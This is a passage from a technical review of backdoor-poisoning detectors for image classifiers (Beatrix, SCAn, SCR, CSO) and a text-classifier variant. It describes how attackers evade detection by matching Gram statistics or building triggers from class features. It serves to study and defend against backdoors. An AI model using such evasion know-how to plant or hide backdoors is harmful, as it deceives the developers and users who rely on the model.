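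*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* also tested networks that an attacker had trained to hide the difference, by pushing the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a moderate push cut the TPR at a 1% FPR to 51.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.8%, and the trigger still worked on 94.6% of images. A stronger push cut the TPR to 14.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%. On GTSRB, the moderate push left the TPR at 93.6%. This attacker controlled the training process, which someone who only contributes poisoned images cannot do.

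### Treating the entries one by one

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* rejects a more natural way to judge a list of numbers, which is to fit a joint normal distribution to the clean lists and compute a Mahalanobis distance. Its reason is that 30 clean images are far too few to estimate the covariance matrix, which would have about 8.6 billion different entries for one order of a layer with 512 channels.

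The paper adds that the Gram matrix already accounts for correlations. This is true of correlations between channels within an image, but Beatrix does not model how the matrix's entries vary together from one image to the next, which a joint distribution would also describe.

Beatrix cannot detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose two entries rise and fall together in clean images, so that both are near 4 in dull photographs and near 12 in vivid ones. An image with 4 for one entry and 12 for the other is unlike any clean image, but each value is well within its own range.

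Beatrix also counts the same deviation many times. If a clean image activates every channel twice as strongly as usual, all of its entries are four times as large, at every order. Every entry whose MAD is less than 0.3 times its median then falls outside its range, so one harmless difference adds to the score as thousands of separate anomalies. The resampled threshold accounts for this only if the references include such images. Dividing each image's maps by their overall size would remove the effect, but also some of the evidence if the trigger makes activations stronger.

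The defender can store the sum of each row of the Gram matrix instead of every entry. Sastry and Oore did this, which reduced 131,328 numbers per order to 512 and changed their results by less than half a percent. These sums are few enough to model jointly if the defender pools many classes and applies shrinkage, as for SCAn. Such a test could detect some of the unusual combinations that Beatrix misses, if the classes vary in similar ways.

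## Testing a class without assuming a bell curve

Beatrix's deviation score flags single images. To decide whether a whole class is infected, Beatrix separates the class's flagged images from the rest and measures how much the two groups differ. It uses a form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which makes no assumption about the shape of either group's distribution. SCAn instead compares the averages of two groups and assumes that both have the same bell-shaped spread.

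### From similarity to distance

A kernel is a function that gives any two points a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Identical points have a similarity of 1, and the width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 2, numbers 2 apart have a similarity of 0.607, numbers 4 apart 0.135, and numbers 6 apart 0.011.

If x stays fixed and y varies, the kernel traces a curve with its peak at x. This curve is the embedding of x, and the average of the curves of all points in a group is the group's mean embedding. MMD is the distance between two groups' mean embeddings. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that it depends only on average similarities:

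MMD² = (average within group 1) + (average within group 2) − 2 × (average between the groups)

The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. If we average a smooth function of limited size over each group, MMD is the largest difference between the two averages that any such function can give.

In this example, σ = 2 and the two groups are {4, 6} and {2, 8}, which both average 5. Each group has four ordered pairs, including each number paired with itself.

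- Within {4, 6}, the average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803.
- Within {2, 8}, it is (1 + 1 + 0.011 + 0.011)/4 = 0.506.
- Between the groups, two pairs are 2 apart and two are 4 apart, so it is (0.607 + 0.607 + 0.135 + 0.135)/4 = 0.371.

MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.506 − 0.742 = 0.567. A comparison of averages would give zero.

The Gaussian kernel detects the difference in spread because it contains every power of the data. For single numbers, it expands to

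k(x, y) = exp(−x²/2σ²) × exp(−y²/2σ²) × Σ (xy/σ²)ⁿ / n!

where n runs from 0 to infinity. Each term is a function of x times the same function of y. The kernel therefore multiplies two infinite lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the nth entry for x is proportional to xⁿ exp(−x²/2σ²). Averaging these lists over a group gives damped versions of its mean, mean square, mean cube and so on, and MMD compares all of them at once.

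A kernel is called characteristic if this averaging loses no information, so that two populations have the same mean embedding only if they are identical (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*). The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not. For example, the groups {−1, 1} and {−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2} both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the MMD between them is zero with the kernel (1 + xy)². With a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the MMD² is 0.15.

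This guarantee applies to whole populations. With limited data, the result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.2 in the first example, no number counts as similar to any other, and MMD² is 1 for any two groups of two well-separated numbers. If σ is 20, all the numbers count as similar, and MMD² falls to 0.0003. A very wide kernel mostly measures the difference between averages, which Beatrix was designed to avoid relying on.

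*Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of points, which is a common choice. It cites a finding that a larger σ does not change the test's power, but the example shows that this is not true for every kind of difference.

### The regularized form

Beatrix subtracts two penalties from MMD². The result is the regularized MMD (RMMD) that Danafar, Rancoita and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Testing Hypotheses by Regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*:

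RMMD = MMD² − λ₁‖μ₁‖² − λ₂‖μ₂‖²

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean embeddings, and ‖μ₁‖² is the average similarity within group 1. RMMD equals MMD² when both λ are 0. When both are 1, the within-group averages cancel, leaving −2 times the average similarity between the groups.

Danafar and colleagues recommend 1. They write the variance of the statistic as 4[(1 − λ)² var(W) + var(B)], where W contains the within-group similarities and B the between-group ones. This is smallest at λ = 1, and they conclude that the test is then most powerful. The argument has two gaps. It omits the covariance between W and B, which come from the same points. It also ignores the change in what the statistic measures, as these examples with σ = 2 show:

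| Groups | MMD² | RMMD with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {4, 6} and {4, 6} | 0 | −1.61 |
| {4, 6} and {2, 8} | 0.57 | −0.74 |
| {0, 10, 20, 30} and {0, 10, 20, 30} | 0 | −0.50 |

The two groups in the last pair are identical but have the highest RMMD, because their points are far apart. With λ = 1, a clean class with very diverse images can therefore score higher than a poisoned class whose images are much alike. Setting each class's σ from the median distance within that class would remove differences in overall scale.

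Regularization does help in practice when one group is small. The within-group averages include each point's comparison with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1 and inflates MMD² by up to 1/n for a group of n points. If Beatrix flags only ten images in a small class, the inflation can reach 0.1. Setting λ = 1 removes these self-comparisons. Gretton and colleagues' unbiased estimate also removes them, but it can be negative. For {4, 6} and {2, 8} it is −0.12, so two points per group are far too few to establish a difference.

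*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* uses RMMD because the two groups can be small and unequal in size. It does not state its values for λ or the kernel width, so anyone who reimplements the test has to choose them.

### The anomaly index

Beatrix computes an RMMD value R for every class and converts it to an anomaly index as SCAn does, with the same threshold of e². Suppose nine clean classes have R values of −0.90, −0.89 and so on up to −0.82, and the target class has −0.40. The median is −0.855 and the scaled MAD is 0.037, so the target class's index is 0.455/0.037, or about 12. No clean class has an index above 1.3.

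The paper repeats SCAn's claim that an index this high gives a confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁹, but bases it on RMMD being approximately normal in large samples. That result describes how RMMD varies across repeated samples from the same two populations. Different classes have different populations, so their R values need not follow a bell curve.

### The two groups were chosen to differ

An MMD test normally checks whether two samples could come from the same population. To see how large MMD gets by chance, the analyst can shuffle the points between the samples many times, recomputing it after each shuffle. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this works because the points are exchangeable if both samples come from one population.

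Beatrix's two groups are not exchangeable, even in a clean class, because it sorts images by whether they score above or below a threshold. Suppose the scores of 1,000 clean images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold flags the top 5%. The flagged images average 2.06 and the rest average −0.11. An ordinary test of this difference gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰, even though all the images come from one population.

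Statisticians call this double dipping, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines as naively using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The threshold comes from separate clean references, but that does not solve the problem, because each suspect image's score still decides which group it joins. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) found the same fault in tests that split the data before clustering.

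In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) extended Chen and Witten's correction for clustering to features that a neural network computes. They tested it on 10,000 simulated datasets without clusters in each setting. Their method kept the false positive rate within the intended 5%, while the ordinary test exceeded it in every setting. But their theory requires a network trained on data other than the data being tested. A defender looking for a backdoor usually trains the network on the images being tested, so the method does not apply.

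Comparing classes partly solves the problem. Beatrix splits every class by score, so the selection inflates R in clean classes too, and the median R across classes shows by how much. In the example above, a clean class has a gap of 2.17 between the average scores of its two groups. If 100 of the 1,000 images are poisoned and their scores average 6, the gap grows to 4.89, which should stand out. If they average only 2, the gap is 2.43, barely more than in a clean class. MMD may still find a difference, because it also compares other aspects of the images.

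The comparison also requires most classes to be clean, as SCAn's comparison does. The clean classes must be similar to one another in diversity and in the share of images flagged.

SCR fits a direction to each class's images and then scores the same images along it. Yang and colleagues tested it without the step that first compares classes and selects the unusual ones. The share of poison caught hardly changed, but the average false positive rate rose from below 2% to between 47% and 63%, depending on the dataset. They explain that the fitted direction can follow accidental patterns in a clean class, which raises the scores of that class's images above those of the references.

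A defender can also count the flagged images, which avoids the selection problem because the expected number in a clean class is known in advance. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 50 of 1,000 clean images should exceed the threshold, give or take 7. In the example with weak poison, about 109 do. The threshold is uncertain, but if it comes from 300 pooled references, the true false alarm rate should usually be between about 2.5% and 7.5%. A count of 109 would still be suspicious if the class's clean images score like the references.

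### Results for whole classes

The main evidence for Beatrix's class-level test comes from experiments published in 2022 and 2023. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* used Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack to produce 43 infected GTSRB networks, one for each possible target class, and 10 infected CIFAR-10 networks. For comparison, it infected 172 GTSRB and 40 CIFAR-10 networks with four fixed, source-agnostic triggers. Each test had to identify the one infected class in each network.

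The paper summarises the results with the F1 score, 2PQ/(P + Q), where P is the share of infected classes found and Q is precision, the share of flagged classes that are infected. F1 is high only when both P and Q are high. The last row of the table shows a third experiment, on a subset of ImageNet.

| Trigger and dataset | Infected networks | Beatrix | SCAn | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
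| Source-agnostic, GTSRB | 172 | 96.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% |
| Source-agnostic, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 92.7% | 91.4% | 79.1% |
| Sample-specific, GTSRB | 43 | 91.1% | 36.9% | 11.1% |
| Sample-specific, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9% | 47.1% | 42.1% |
| Invisible sample-specific, ImageNet | 20 | 91.9% | 51.6% | 50.7% |

Beatrix has almost no advantage over SCAn on fixed triggers. SCAn's good results on those triggers suggest that the paper's reimplementation of it works, so SCAn's failure on sample-specific triggers is probably not due to a programming error.

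The percentages imply the following counts for sample-specific triggers on GTSRB, where the 43 networks had 43 infected classes and 1,806 clean ones. Beatrix found 41 infected classes and raised 6 false alarms, while SCAn found 19 and raised 41. Activation clustering found 32 but also flagged about 500 clean classes. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix found all ten infected classes with two false alarms, but ten networks are a small sample. A test that finds only 74% of infected classes would still find all ten about once in twenty tries.

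These networks also differ from ones that a developer trains on poisoned images, because the input-aware attack trains the trigger generator and the classifier together, which requires the attacker to control the training. The attack also poisons many images. Each image has a 10% chance of being poisoned, so a CIFAR-10 network sees about as many triggered images under the target label as genuine ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that poison only a few images.

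The ImageNet experiment is closer to ordinary data poisoning. Its attack uses a separate pretrained network to hide a short text string in each image as faint noise. The string represents the target class, but the noise differs from image to image. Beatrix found 17 of the 20 infected classes with no false alarms. SCAn found 8 with 3 false alarms, and activation clustering found 18 with 33 false alarms.

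In single networks, Beatrix also identified target classes whose triggers were reflections, slight warping of the image, or a blend of an airplane and an automobile. The paper reports no experiments on TaCT. An attacker who controls training can make poisoned images match Beatrix's statistics, but doing so reduces accuracy.

### How much the kernel test contributes

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tested whether MMD matters by keeping the deviation scores but replacing RMMD with a Mahalanobis distance between the two groups. On GTSRB, F1 fell from 91.1% to 75.0%, as the modified test found 33 infected classes instead of 41 and raised 12 false alarms instead of 6. On CIFAR-10, F1 fell from 90.9% to 15.4%, and the modified test found only one of the ten infected classes.

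The paper attributes the drop to the assumption that features are normally distributed, but the drop has at least two other possible causes. A Mahalanobis distance between averages misses differences in spread even when both groups are normally distributed. It also needs a covariance matrix, and a poor estimate of that matrix could cause much of the drop. Repeating the experiment with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance would help separate these explanations. The ablation also omits plain MMD, so it provides no evidence that the regularization helps.

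### Later tests of the scores

MMD can only compare the groups that the deviation scores give it, and in later experiments these scores were much less reliable. Yang and colleagues tested the same hidden-string attack in 2026, counting single images instead of classes:

| Dataset | Poisoned share of the dataset | Poison caught by Beatrix | Poison caught by SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 87.9% | 95.9% |
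| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 6.3% | 99.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1% | 87.9% | 97.1% |

SCAn had almost no false positives on any of the three datasets, while Beatrix flagged 3% to 6% of the clean images. The ranking was the opposite in the ImageNet experiment, where Beatrix also caught 98.5% of individual poisoned images.

SCAn may have succeeded because the noise, though it differs between images, carries the same string. If the network learns to recognise the string, the features of all poisoned images may shift in a similar direction, which is what SCAn tests for. This does not explain why SCAn did so badly on ImageNet, where the attack also used a common string. The amount of poison may have mattered, since J depends on the poisoned share of the class.

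The CIFAR-100 result shows how a weak score can undermine the class-level test. At a 5% poisoning rate, about 2,500 poisoned images join the target class's 500 clean images. If Beatrix flags 6.3% of the poisoned images and 3.3% of the clean ones, poisoned images make up about 90% of the flagged group and about 83% of the remaining group. The two groups have almost the same composition, so even a perfect measure of distance would show little difference between them.

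The defender can make the scores better at detecting poison by changing how the network is trained. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) uses a training method that favours parameters that can change slightly with little effect on the network's error. On the hidden-string attack, this raised the share of poison that Beatrix caught from 35.7% to 100%, with a false positive rate of about 5% in both cases.

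Yang and colleagues found a smaller and less consistent benefit. Averaged over all their attacks, this kind of training raised Beatrix's detection rate by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 31 on CIFAR-100 and 24 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it made some attacks harder to detect. For one that blends a fixed pattern into each image, the detection rate fell from 96% to 73%. A defender who can train two networks could run the test on both.

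## Removing each sample's ordinary content before testing the class

SCAn measures every image in a class from the same point, the estimated identity of the class. Much of the distance from that point comes from harmless differences in pose or lighting, which can hide a small shift caused by a trigger. SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization) instead gives each image its own baseline by rebuilding the image's features from clean images of the same class. It then subtracts that baseline from the image's actual features and tests the remainder for signs of poisoning.

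### The algorithm

Let h be the features of a suspect image, and h₁ to h_m the features of the m clean references for its labelled class. Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the features of all suspect images and references.
2. For each suspect image, find the weights α₁ to α_m that minimise ‖h − Σα_jh_j‖² + λΣα_j². No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to 1.
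3. Subtract the reconstruction to get the residual, r = h − Σα_jh_j.
4. For each class, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the residuals: p(r) = (1 − π)N(0, I) + πN(u, I). The first group is fixed at zero, and the second lies at an unknown shift u and makes up a share π of the class.
5. Compute the shift strength U = ‖u‖/√d, where d is the number of features. Keep only the classes whose U is more than 10 MADs above the median over all classes.
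6. In the remaining classes, score each image by the projection of its residual on the shift, s = uᵀr/‖u‖.
7. Rebuild each clean reference from the other m − 1 references of its class and score its residual in the same way. Flag every suspect image whose score exceeds τ = s̄ + tσ̂√(1 + 1/m), where s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

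The reconstruction in step 2 is a convex combination, which is a weighted average with no negative weights. It lies among the references, so it cannot extrapolate towards a poisoned image far outside them. The ridge penalty, λΣα_j², discourages reliance on a few references. Each reference has its own quirks, and subtracting the reconstruction adds them to the residual. If the quirks are independent and have variance v in each feature, they add a variance of vΣα_j², which is v for a single reference and v/30 for 30 equally weighted ones.

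Expectation-maximization fits the mixture in step 4. It alternates between estimating the probability that each image belongs to the shifted group and updating u to the average residual, weighted by those probabilities. The average probability becomes the new π, which must stay within preset limits.

SCR doesn't multiply the median absolute deviation by 1.4826, so its threshold of 10 corresponds to about 6.7 on SCAn's scale, close to SCAn's 7.4. Unlike SCAn, it flags only classes whose scores are above the median.

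The t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty in a mean and standard deviation estimated from few references. With 30 references and a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.50 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 if both were known exactly. With three references, the threshold is 8.04.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a class has clean references at (0, 0), (12, 0) and (6, 1). A trigger moves an image from (9.5, 0) to (9.5, 3.5).

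The average of the references is (6, 0.33), so subtracting the class mean leaves (3.5, 3.17), where the harmless horizontal difference is larger than the trigger's effect. SCR instead gives weights of one half to (12, 0) and (6, 1) and none to (0, 0). The reconstruction is therefore (9, 0.5), and the residual is (0.5, 3), which keeps most of the trigger's effect but only a seventh of the harmless difference.

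Any λ up to 12 gives the same weights in this example. A very large λ pushes all three weights towards one third, which turns the reconstruction back into the class mean.

A second poisoned image at (2.5, 3.5) has a residual of (−0.5, 3), so the average of the two residuals is (0, 3). If u equals this average, both images score 3. When λ is zero, a clean image at (4, 0.3) has no residual because it lies inside the triangle formed by the references.

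Rebuilding each reference from the other two gives scores of −1, −1 and 1, with a mean of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 1.15. The threshold is therefore about 8.95, so SCR misses both poisoned images. If there were thirty references whose scores had the same mean and standard deviation, the threshold would be 2.56, and SCR would flag both images.

Clean images are harder to rebuild from references in real data than in the example. Thirty references span at most 29 of the 8,192 dimensions in a typical layer, so hardly any clean image can be rebuilt exactly. SCR can remove only the kinds of variation that the references also show, such as common poses and backgrounds.

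Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with BAAT, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a change to an attribute of the image. Poisoned images made up 10% of the target class. In a two-dimensional plot, clean and poisoned images overlapped in the original features but separated more clearly in the residuals. Only the target class passed the screening in step 5.

### Why the projection is the right score under this model

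For a residual r, the log of the likelihood ratio between the shifted group and the group at zero is

−½‖r − u‖² + ½‖r‖² = uᵀr − ½‖u‖² = ‖u‖s − ½‖u‖²

Within a class, u is the same for every image, so the likelihood ratio rises with s, and ranking images by their projection gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. In the example, a poisoned image with a score of 3 has a log-ratio of 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5, so it is about 90 times as likely under the shifted group as under the unshifted one. For the clean image with no residual, the ratio is about 1 to 90.

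This result depends on the identity covariance. With another covariance Σ, the best direction is Σ⁻¹u, which corresponds to the direction SCAn uses. Suppose the residuals have a variance of 9 along one axis and 0.25 along the other, and the shift u is (3, 1). Projecting onto u separates the two groups by 1.1 standard deviations, while projecting onto Σ⁻¹u separates them by 2.2.

### How the assumptions differ from SCAn's

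| | SCAn | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One estimated identity for the class | A separate reconstruction for each image |
| Spread within each group | S_ε, estimated from clean references | Identity matrix |
| Positions of the two groups | Both free | One fixed at zero, one free |
| Share of each group | Left out of the likelihood | Estimated as π |
| Class statistic | Gain in likelihood, J | Length of the shift, U |

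SCR fixes the covariance, so it loses SCAn's extra sensitivity in narrow directions. The loss is small if the reconstruction removes most of the wide, harmless variation. If it doesn't, SCR can mistake one wide population for two, as SCAn can. When π is 10%, a clean class can produce a nonzero u if its residuals have a variance above about 1.11 in some direction, because the EM update multiplies a very small shift by about (1 − π) times the variance in the shift's direction.

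Images in a clean class also share a shift, because the references are a small sample. The average of 30 references typically differs from the true class average by 0.18 standard deviations in each feature, and subtracting it shifts every image in the class by the same error. SCR therefore has to compare classes and, like SCAn, needs most of them to be clean. Yang and colleagues designed SCR for attacks with a single target class and leave multiple targets to future work.

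SCAn's J is smaller when a class contains less poison. At a Mahalanobis distance of 10 in a class of 1,000 images, J is 9,000 for 100 poisoned images but 990 for ten. SCR's U depends on how far the poison lies from zero and not directly on how much there is. This makes U better suited to finding rare poison, but a few odd clean images could also produce a large U. The lower limit on π should reduce that risk by keeping the shifted group from becoming too small.

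SCR relies on the poisoned images shifting in a common direction. If 100 images each moved 10 units in mutually perpendicular directions, their average shift would be only 1 unit long. SCR could therefore miss sample-specific triggers, but it caught at least 99.9% of the poison from BAAT and the hidden-string attack on every dataset. These triggers evidently cause some common shift even though they differ between images. Yang and colleagues did not test the input-aware attack, on which SCAn did badly.

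### What the ablations show

Yang and colleagues replaced one part of SCR at a time. The table gives the average TPR and FPR over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% / 1.96% | 99.9% / 0.43% | 99.8% / 0.23% |
| Subtract the class mean | 90.5% / 0.58% | 77.5% / 0.01% | 44.4% / 0.04% |
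| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.1% / 0.16% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Subtract the mean of the five nearest | 80.1% / 0.37% | 88.4% / 0.01% | 65.6% / 0.04% |
| No class screening | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |
| Score by length of residual | 70.2% / 0.72% | 16.0% / 0.02% | 25.5% / 0.03% |

The nearest reference is probably a poor baseline because subtracting it introduces all of its own peculiarities. With this baseline, SCR flagged nothing on two datasets, so it must have failed at the class screening. The class mean may fail in the same way. With it, SCR averaged 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which is what it would get by catching all the poison in four of nine attacks and none in the other five. If so, individual reconstruction helps mainly by making the target class stand out.

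Scoring residuals by length fails because length adds up variation from every direction. With 8,192 features of variance 1, the squared length of a clean residual has a standard deviation of 128. A shift of 10 units adds 100 to the squared length on average, which is less than one standard deviation. Measured along the direction of the shift, the same shift is ten standard deviations.

With class screening, SCR flagged no class in any of the three original, unpoisoned datasets.

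Full SCR's low false positive rates can understate the share of clean images it removes from a class, because they cover clean images in every class, while SCR removes images only from classes that pass the screening. On CIFAR-10, an FPR of 1.96% is about 960 images. If they all came from the target class, SCR removed nearly a fifth of its clean images. The same calculation gives about two fifths on CIFAR-100 and nearly half on Tiny ImageNet.

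The threshold's nominal false-alarm rate of 1% therefore poorly predicts how many clean images SCR will remove from a flagged class. Subtracting the class mean instead came much closer to that rate on CIFAR-100, with about five false alarms in a class of 500, but it missed more poisoned images. The published ablations do not show why fitting the weights produces so many more false alarms.

### Comparing the importance of a pixel within each class

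SCR needs clean references and a majority of clean classes. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) avoids both requirements by comparing images within a class. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. For example, if 80% of one sample and 30% of the other lie below some value, the gap at that value is 0.5.

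The method first trains a simple network, with one or two convolutional layers, on the suspect data. This network should easily learn a small fixed trigger but classify clean images poorly. In each class, the method treats the 20 correctly classified images with the highest scores as suspected poison and the images with the lowest scores as probably clean.

They then find the pixel that, averaged over the suspected images, most influences the difference between the network's scores for this class and its closest rival. The pixel's importance in a single image is the size of the gradient at that pixel, which measures how much a small change to the pixel would change the score difference. If a trigger covers the pixel, the pixel's importance should be distributed differently in the two groups. A class is suspect if the test's p-value is below 0.01, which requires a gap of at least 0.55 when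 each group has 20 images.

The p-value does not give the test's actual false alarm rate, because the network's scores determine the two groups, as in Beatrix, and the suspected images also determine which pixel the test examines. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore use the test only as a first filter. They extract a candidate trigger from each suspect class, paste it onto images from other classes, and discard the candidate if the network rarely reclassifies them as the suspect class.

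Because each class gets its own test, the method can work even when every class is poisoned. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned 10% of the data by moving triggered images from each class to the next. With opaque triggers, the full procedure identified poisoned images with an average F1 score of 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 66.5% on Tiny ImageNet. SCAn scored zero on both, which is expected because it looks for unusual classes.

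The F1 score fell to 56.2% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Tiny ImageNet when the triggers were faint (90% transparent) and every class was poisoned. These scores measure the whole procedure, not the accuracy of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test alone. The method also assumes a fixed trigger, so it does not cover sample-specific attacks.

### When only the trained model is available

A defender who buys a trained network may have no training images to test. Some detectors instead search for an input that makes the network favour a particular class as strongly as possible. MMBD, for example, maximises the margin, which is the class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It does this for every class and reports a backdoor if one margin is unusually large.

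A clean class with very distinctive features can also have a large margin. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) deals with this by discouraging the search from using the class's own features. Its method, CSO, applies the idea behind SCR to the search instead of to individual training images.

The motivating example is a linear classifier, which scores an input y for class k as w_kᵀy. Suppose a clean class has weights (0, 5, 0), and its training images lie along the second axis. The target class has weights (3, 0, 2), where the 3 comes from its own features and the 2 from the trigger. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 5 for the clean class and √13, or about 3.6, for the target class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the input must be perpendicular to the class's own training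 images, the highest score becomes 0 for the clean class and 2 for the target class, and the target class stands out.

The argument depends on the assumption that a clean class's weights are a combination of only its own training images. Common training methods also subtract images of other classes from those weights, so the clean class's score would normally shrink but not reach zero.

For a deep network, CSO first uses clean images to learn a mask for each class. The mask selects features that are enough to recognise the class, and the remaining features should not be enough on their own. CSO then adds a penalty to the search when the candidate input's features point in a similar direction to the masked features of clean images. The penalty is zero when the similarity is negative, so the search gains nothing by making the features point in opposite directions.

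CSO needs access to the network's internal features. The main experiments with MMBD also used ten clean images per class, though five worked almost as well. CSO detects whether the network has a backdoor and identifies the likely target class, but it doesn't identify which images were poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, Yang, Miller and Kesidis chose poisoning rates close to the lowest at which each attack still worked. When the attacker put a small patch on images from one source class, CSO raised the share of trials in which MMBD identified the correct target class from 66% to 96%. When the attacker also added as many cover images as mislabelled ones, CSO raised that share from 40% to 70%. With three times as many cover images as mislabelled ones, the share with CSO was 46%. CSO also lowered the false alarm rate on clean networks from 14% to 4%, but this estimate comes from only ten networks, each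 tested five times.

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models that classify text. A film review classifier naturally responds to words such as "captivating", so a search for a trigger finds many of these first. *CSO-LLM* penalises words that move the model's internal features from the original class towards the target class. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", this penalty raised "seriously" from 830th to second place among single-word candidates.

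With at least five classes, the test fits a distribution G to all the margins except the largest, μ*, and computes the p-value 1 − G(μ*)^(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. The exponent corrects for having picked the largest margin. With ten classes and a significance level of 5%, μ* must lie above about 99.4% of the fitted distribution. With fewer than five classes, the test uses a fixed threshold.

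An attacker can respond by building the trigger from the target class's own features. On CIFAR-10, CSO still identified the target class in 90% of trials when the target class was "dog" and the trigger was strongly blended pieces of a dog's face. On text, it missed all ten models with the target class "positive" and the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But other words of praise also activated that backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for the same words in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

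## What the tests catch and miss when the trigger works on one source class only

Tang and colleagues designed TaCT, the source-specific attack with cover samples, and built SCAn to catch it. To test SCAn on GTSRB, they trained 1,376 infected networks, one for each combination of 43 target classes and 32 triggers (four patterns in eight positions each). Each training set contained 800 attack images from one source class and 400 cover images from two other classes. On CIFAR-10, they trained 320 networks, each with 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images from three classes.

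The table shows how many clean classes SCAn, activation clustering and Neural Cleanse each flagged when they found 95% of the infected ones. Neural Cleanse reconstructs triggers from a trained network. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify images of every kind as that class, and it flags the class if that pattern is unusually small.

| Detector | GTSRB, source-agnostic | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
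|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |

On GTSRB, each network has 42 clean classes. SCAn raised about one false alarm for every 16 networks, while activation clustering flagged about 33 clean classes per network and Neural Cleanse about 40. A detector that flags 95% of classes at random also finds 95% of the infected ones, so Neural Cleanse's score was no better than random flagging. It did no better at its usual threshold, where it found 89 of the 1,376 infected classes (6.5%) and flagged 3,096 clean ones (5.4%). Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that works on every kind of image, and a source-specific trigger is not such a pattern.

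SCAn's lead grew when Tang and colleagues required the detectors to find 99.5% of the infected classes. SCAn's false positive rate was then 0.19% on GTSRB and still zero on CIFAR-10, while activation clustering's rose to 90.6% and 47.8%, respectively.

In these figures SCAn ranked infected classes above clean ones, but they don't measure how well its preset threshold of e² works. Fixing the true positive rate means choosing the threshold after learning which classes are infected, which a defender cannot do. The GTSRB attack also used many poisoned images. Adding 800 to a class of average size (912 images) makes it almost half poisoned, which is close to the mix that gives SCAn's statistic J its highest value. On CIFAR-10 the poisoned share was about 17%.

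Tang and colleagues dismissed spectral signatures without publishing a measurement, but other groups have since tested it on TaCT.

### The benchmark that introduced SCR

Yang and colleagues tested SCR and eight other detectors on TaCT. Their CIFAR-10 attack used 2% attack images and 3% cover images, as Tang and colleagues' did. The network was a ResNet-18. Attack images made up 0.5% of the data on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

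Four of the detectors are new here:

- PSBD measures how an image's prediction shifts when dropout switches off random parts of the network.
- FLARE takes activations from many layers and looks for the combination in which suspicious images stand out.
- AGPD compares the directions of the gradients that images produce at a layer's activations.
- Confusion training retrains the network on deliberately mislabelled clean images and flags the suspect images that it still fits.

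The table gives the true and false positive rates for single images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.8% / 5.94% | 100% / 0.98% | 100% / 0.56% |
| SPECTRE, given the target class and amount of poison | 91.8% / 0.17% | 85.2% / 0.07% | 89.0% / 0.02% |
| Confusion training | 82.7% / 4.98% | 95.2% / 1.50% | 99.5% / 1.58% |
| Beatrix with sharpness-aware training | 91.0% / 5.01% | 17.6% / 5.01% | 79.0% / 5.00% |
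| Beatrix | 46.5% / 2.74% | 3.2% / 4.21% | 35.0% / 5.21% |
| AGPD | 95.2% / 0.00% | 0% / 0.06% | 98.0% / 36.0% |
| FLARE | 88.1% / 2.73% | 0% / 0.10% | 0% / 0.50% |
| PSBD | 98.2% / 17.1% | 2.8% / 1.39% | 9.0% / 3.41% |
| SCAn | class not identified | class not identified | class not identified |

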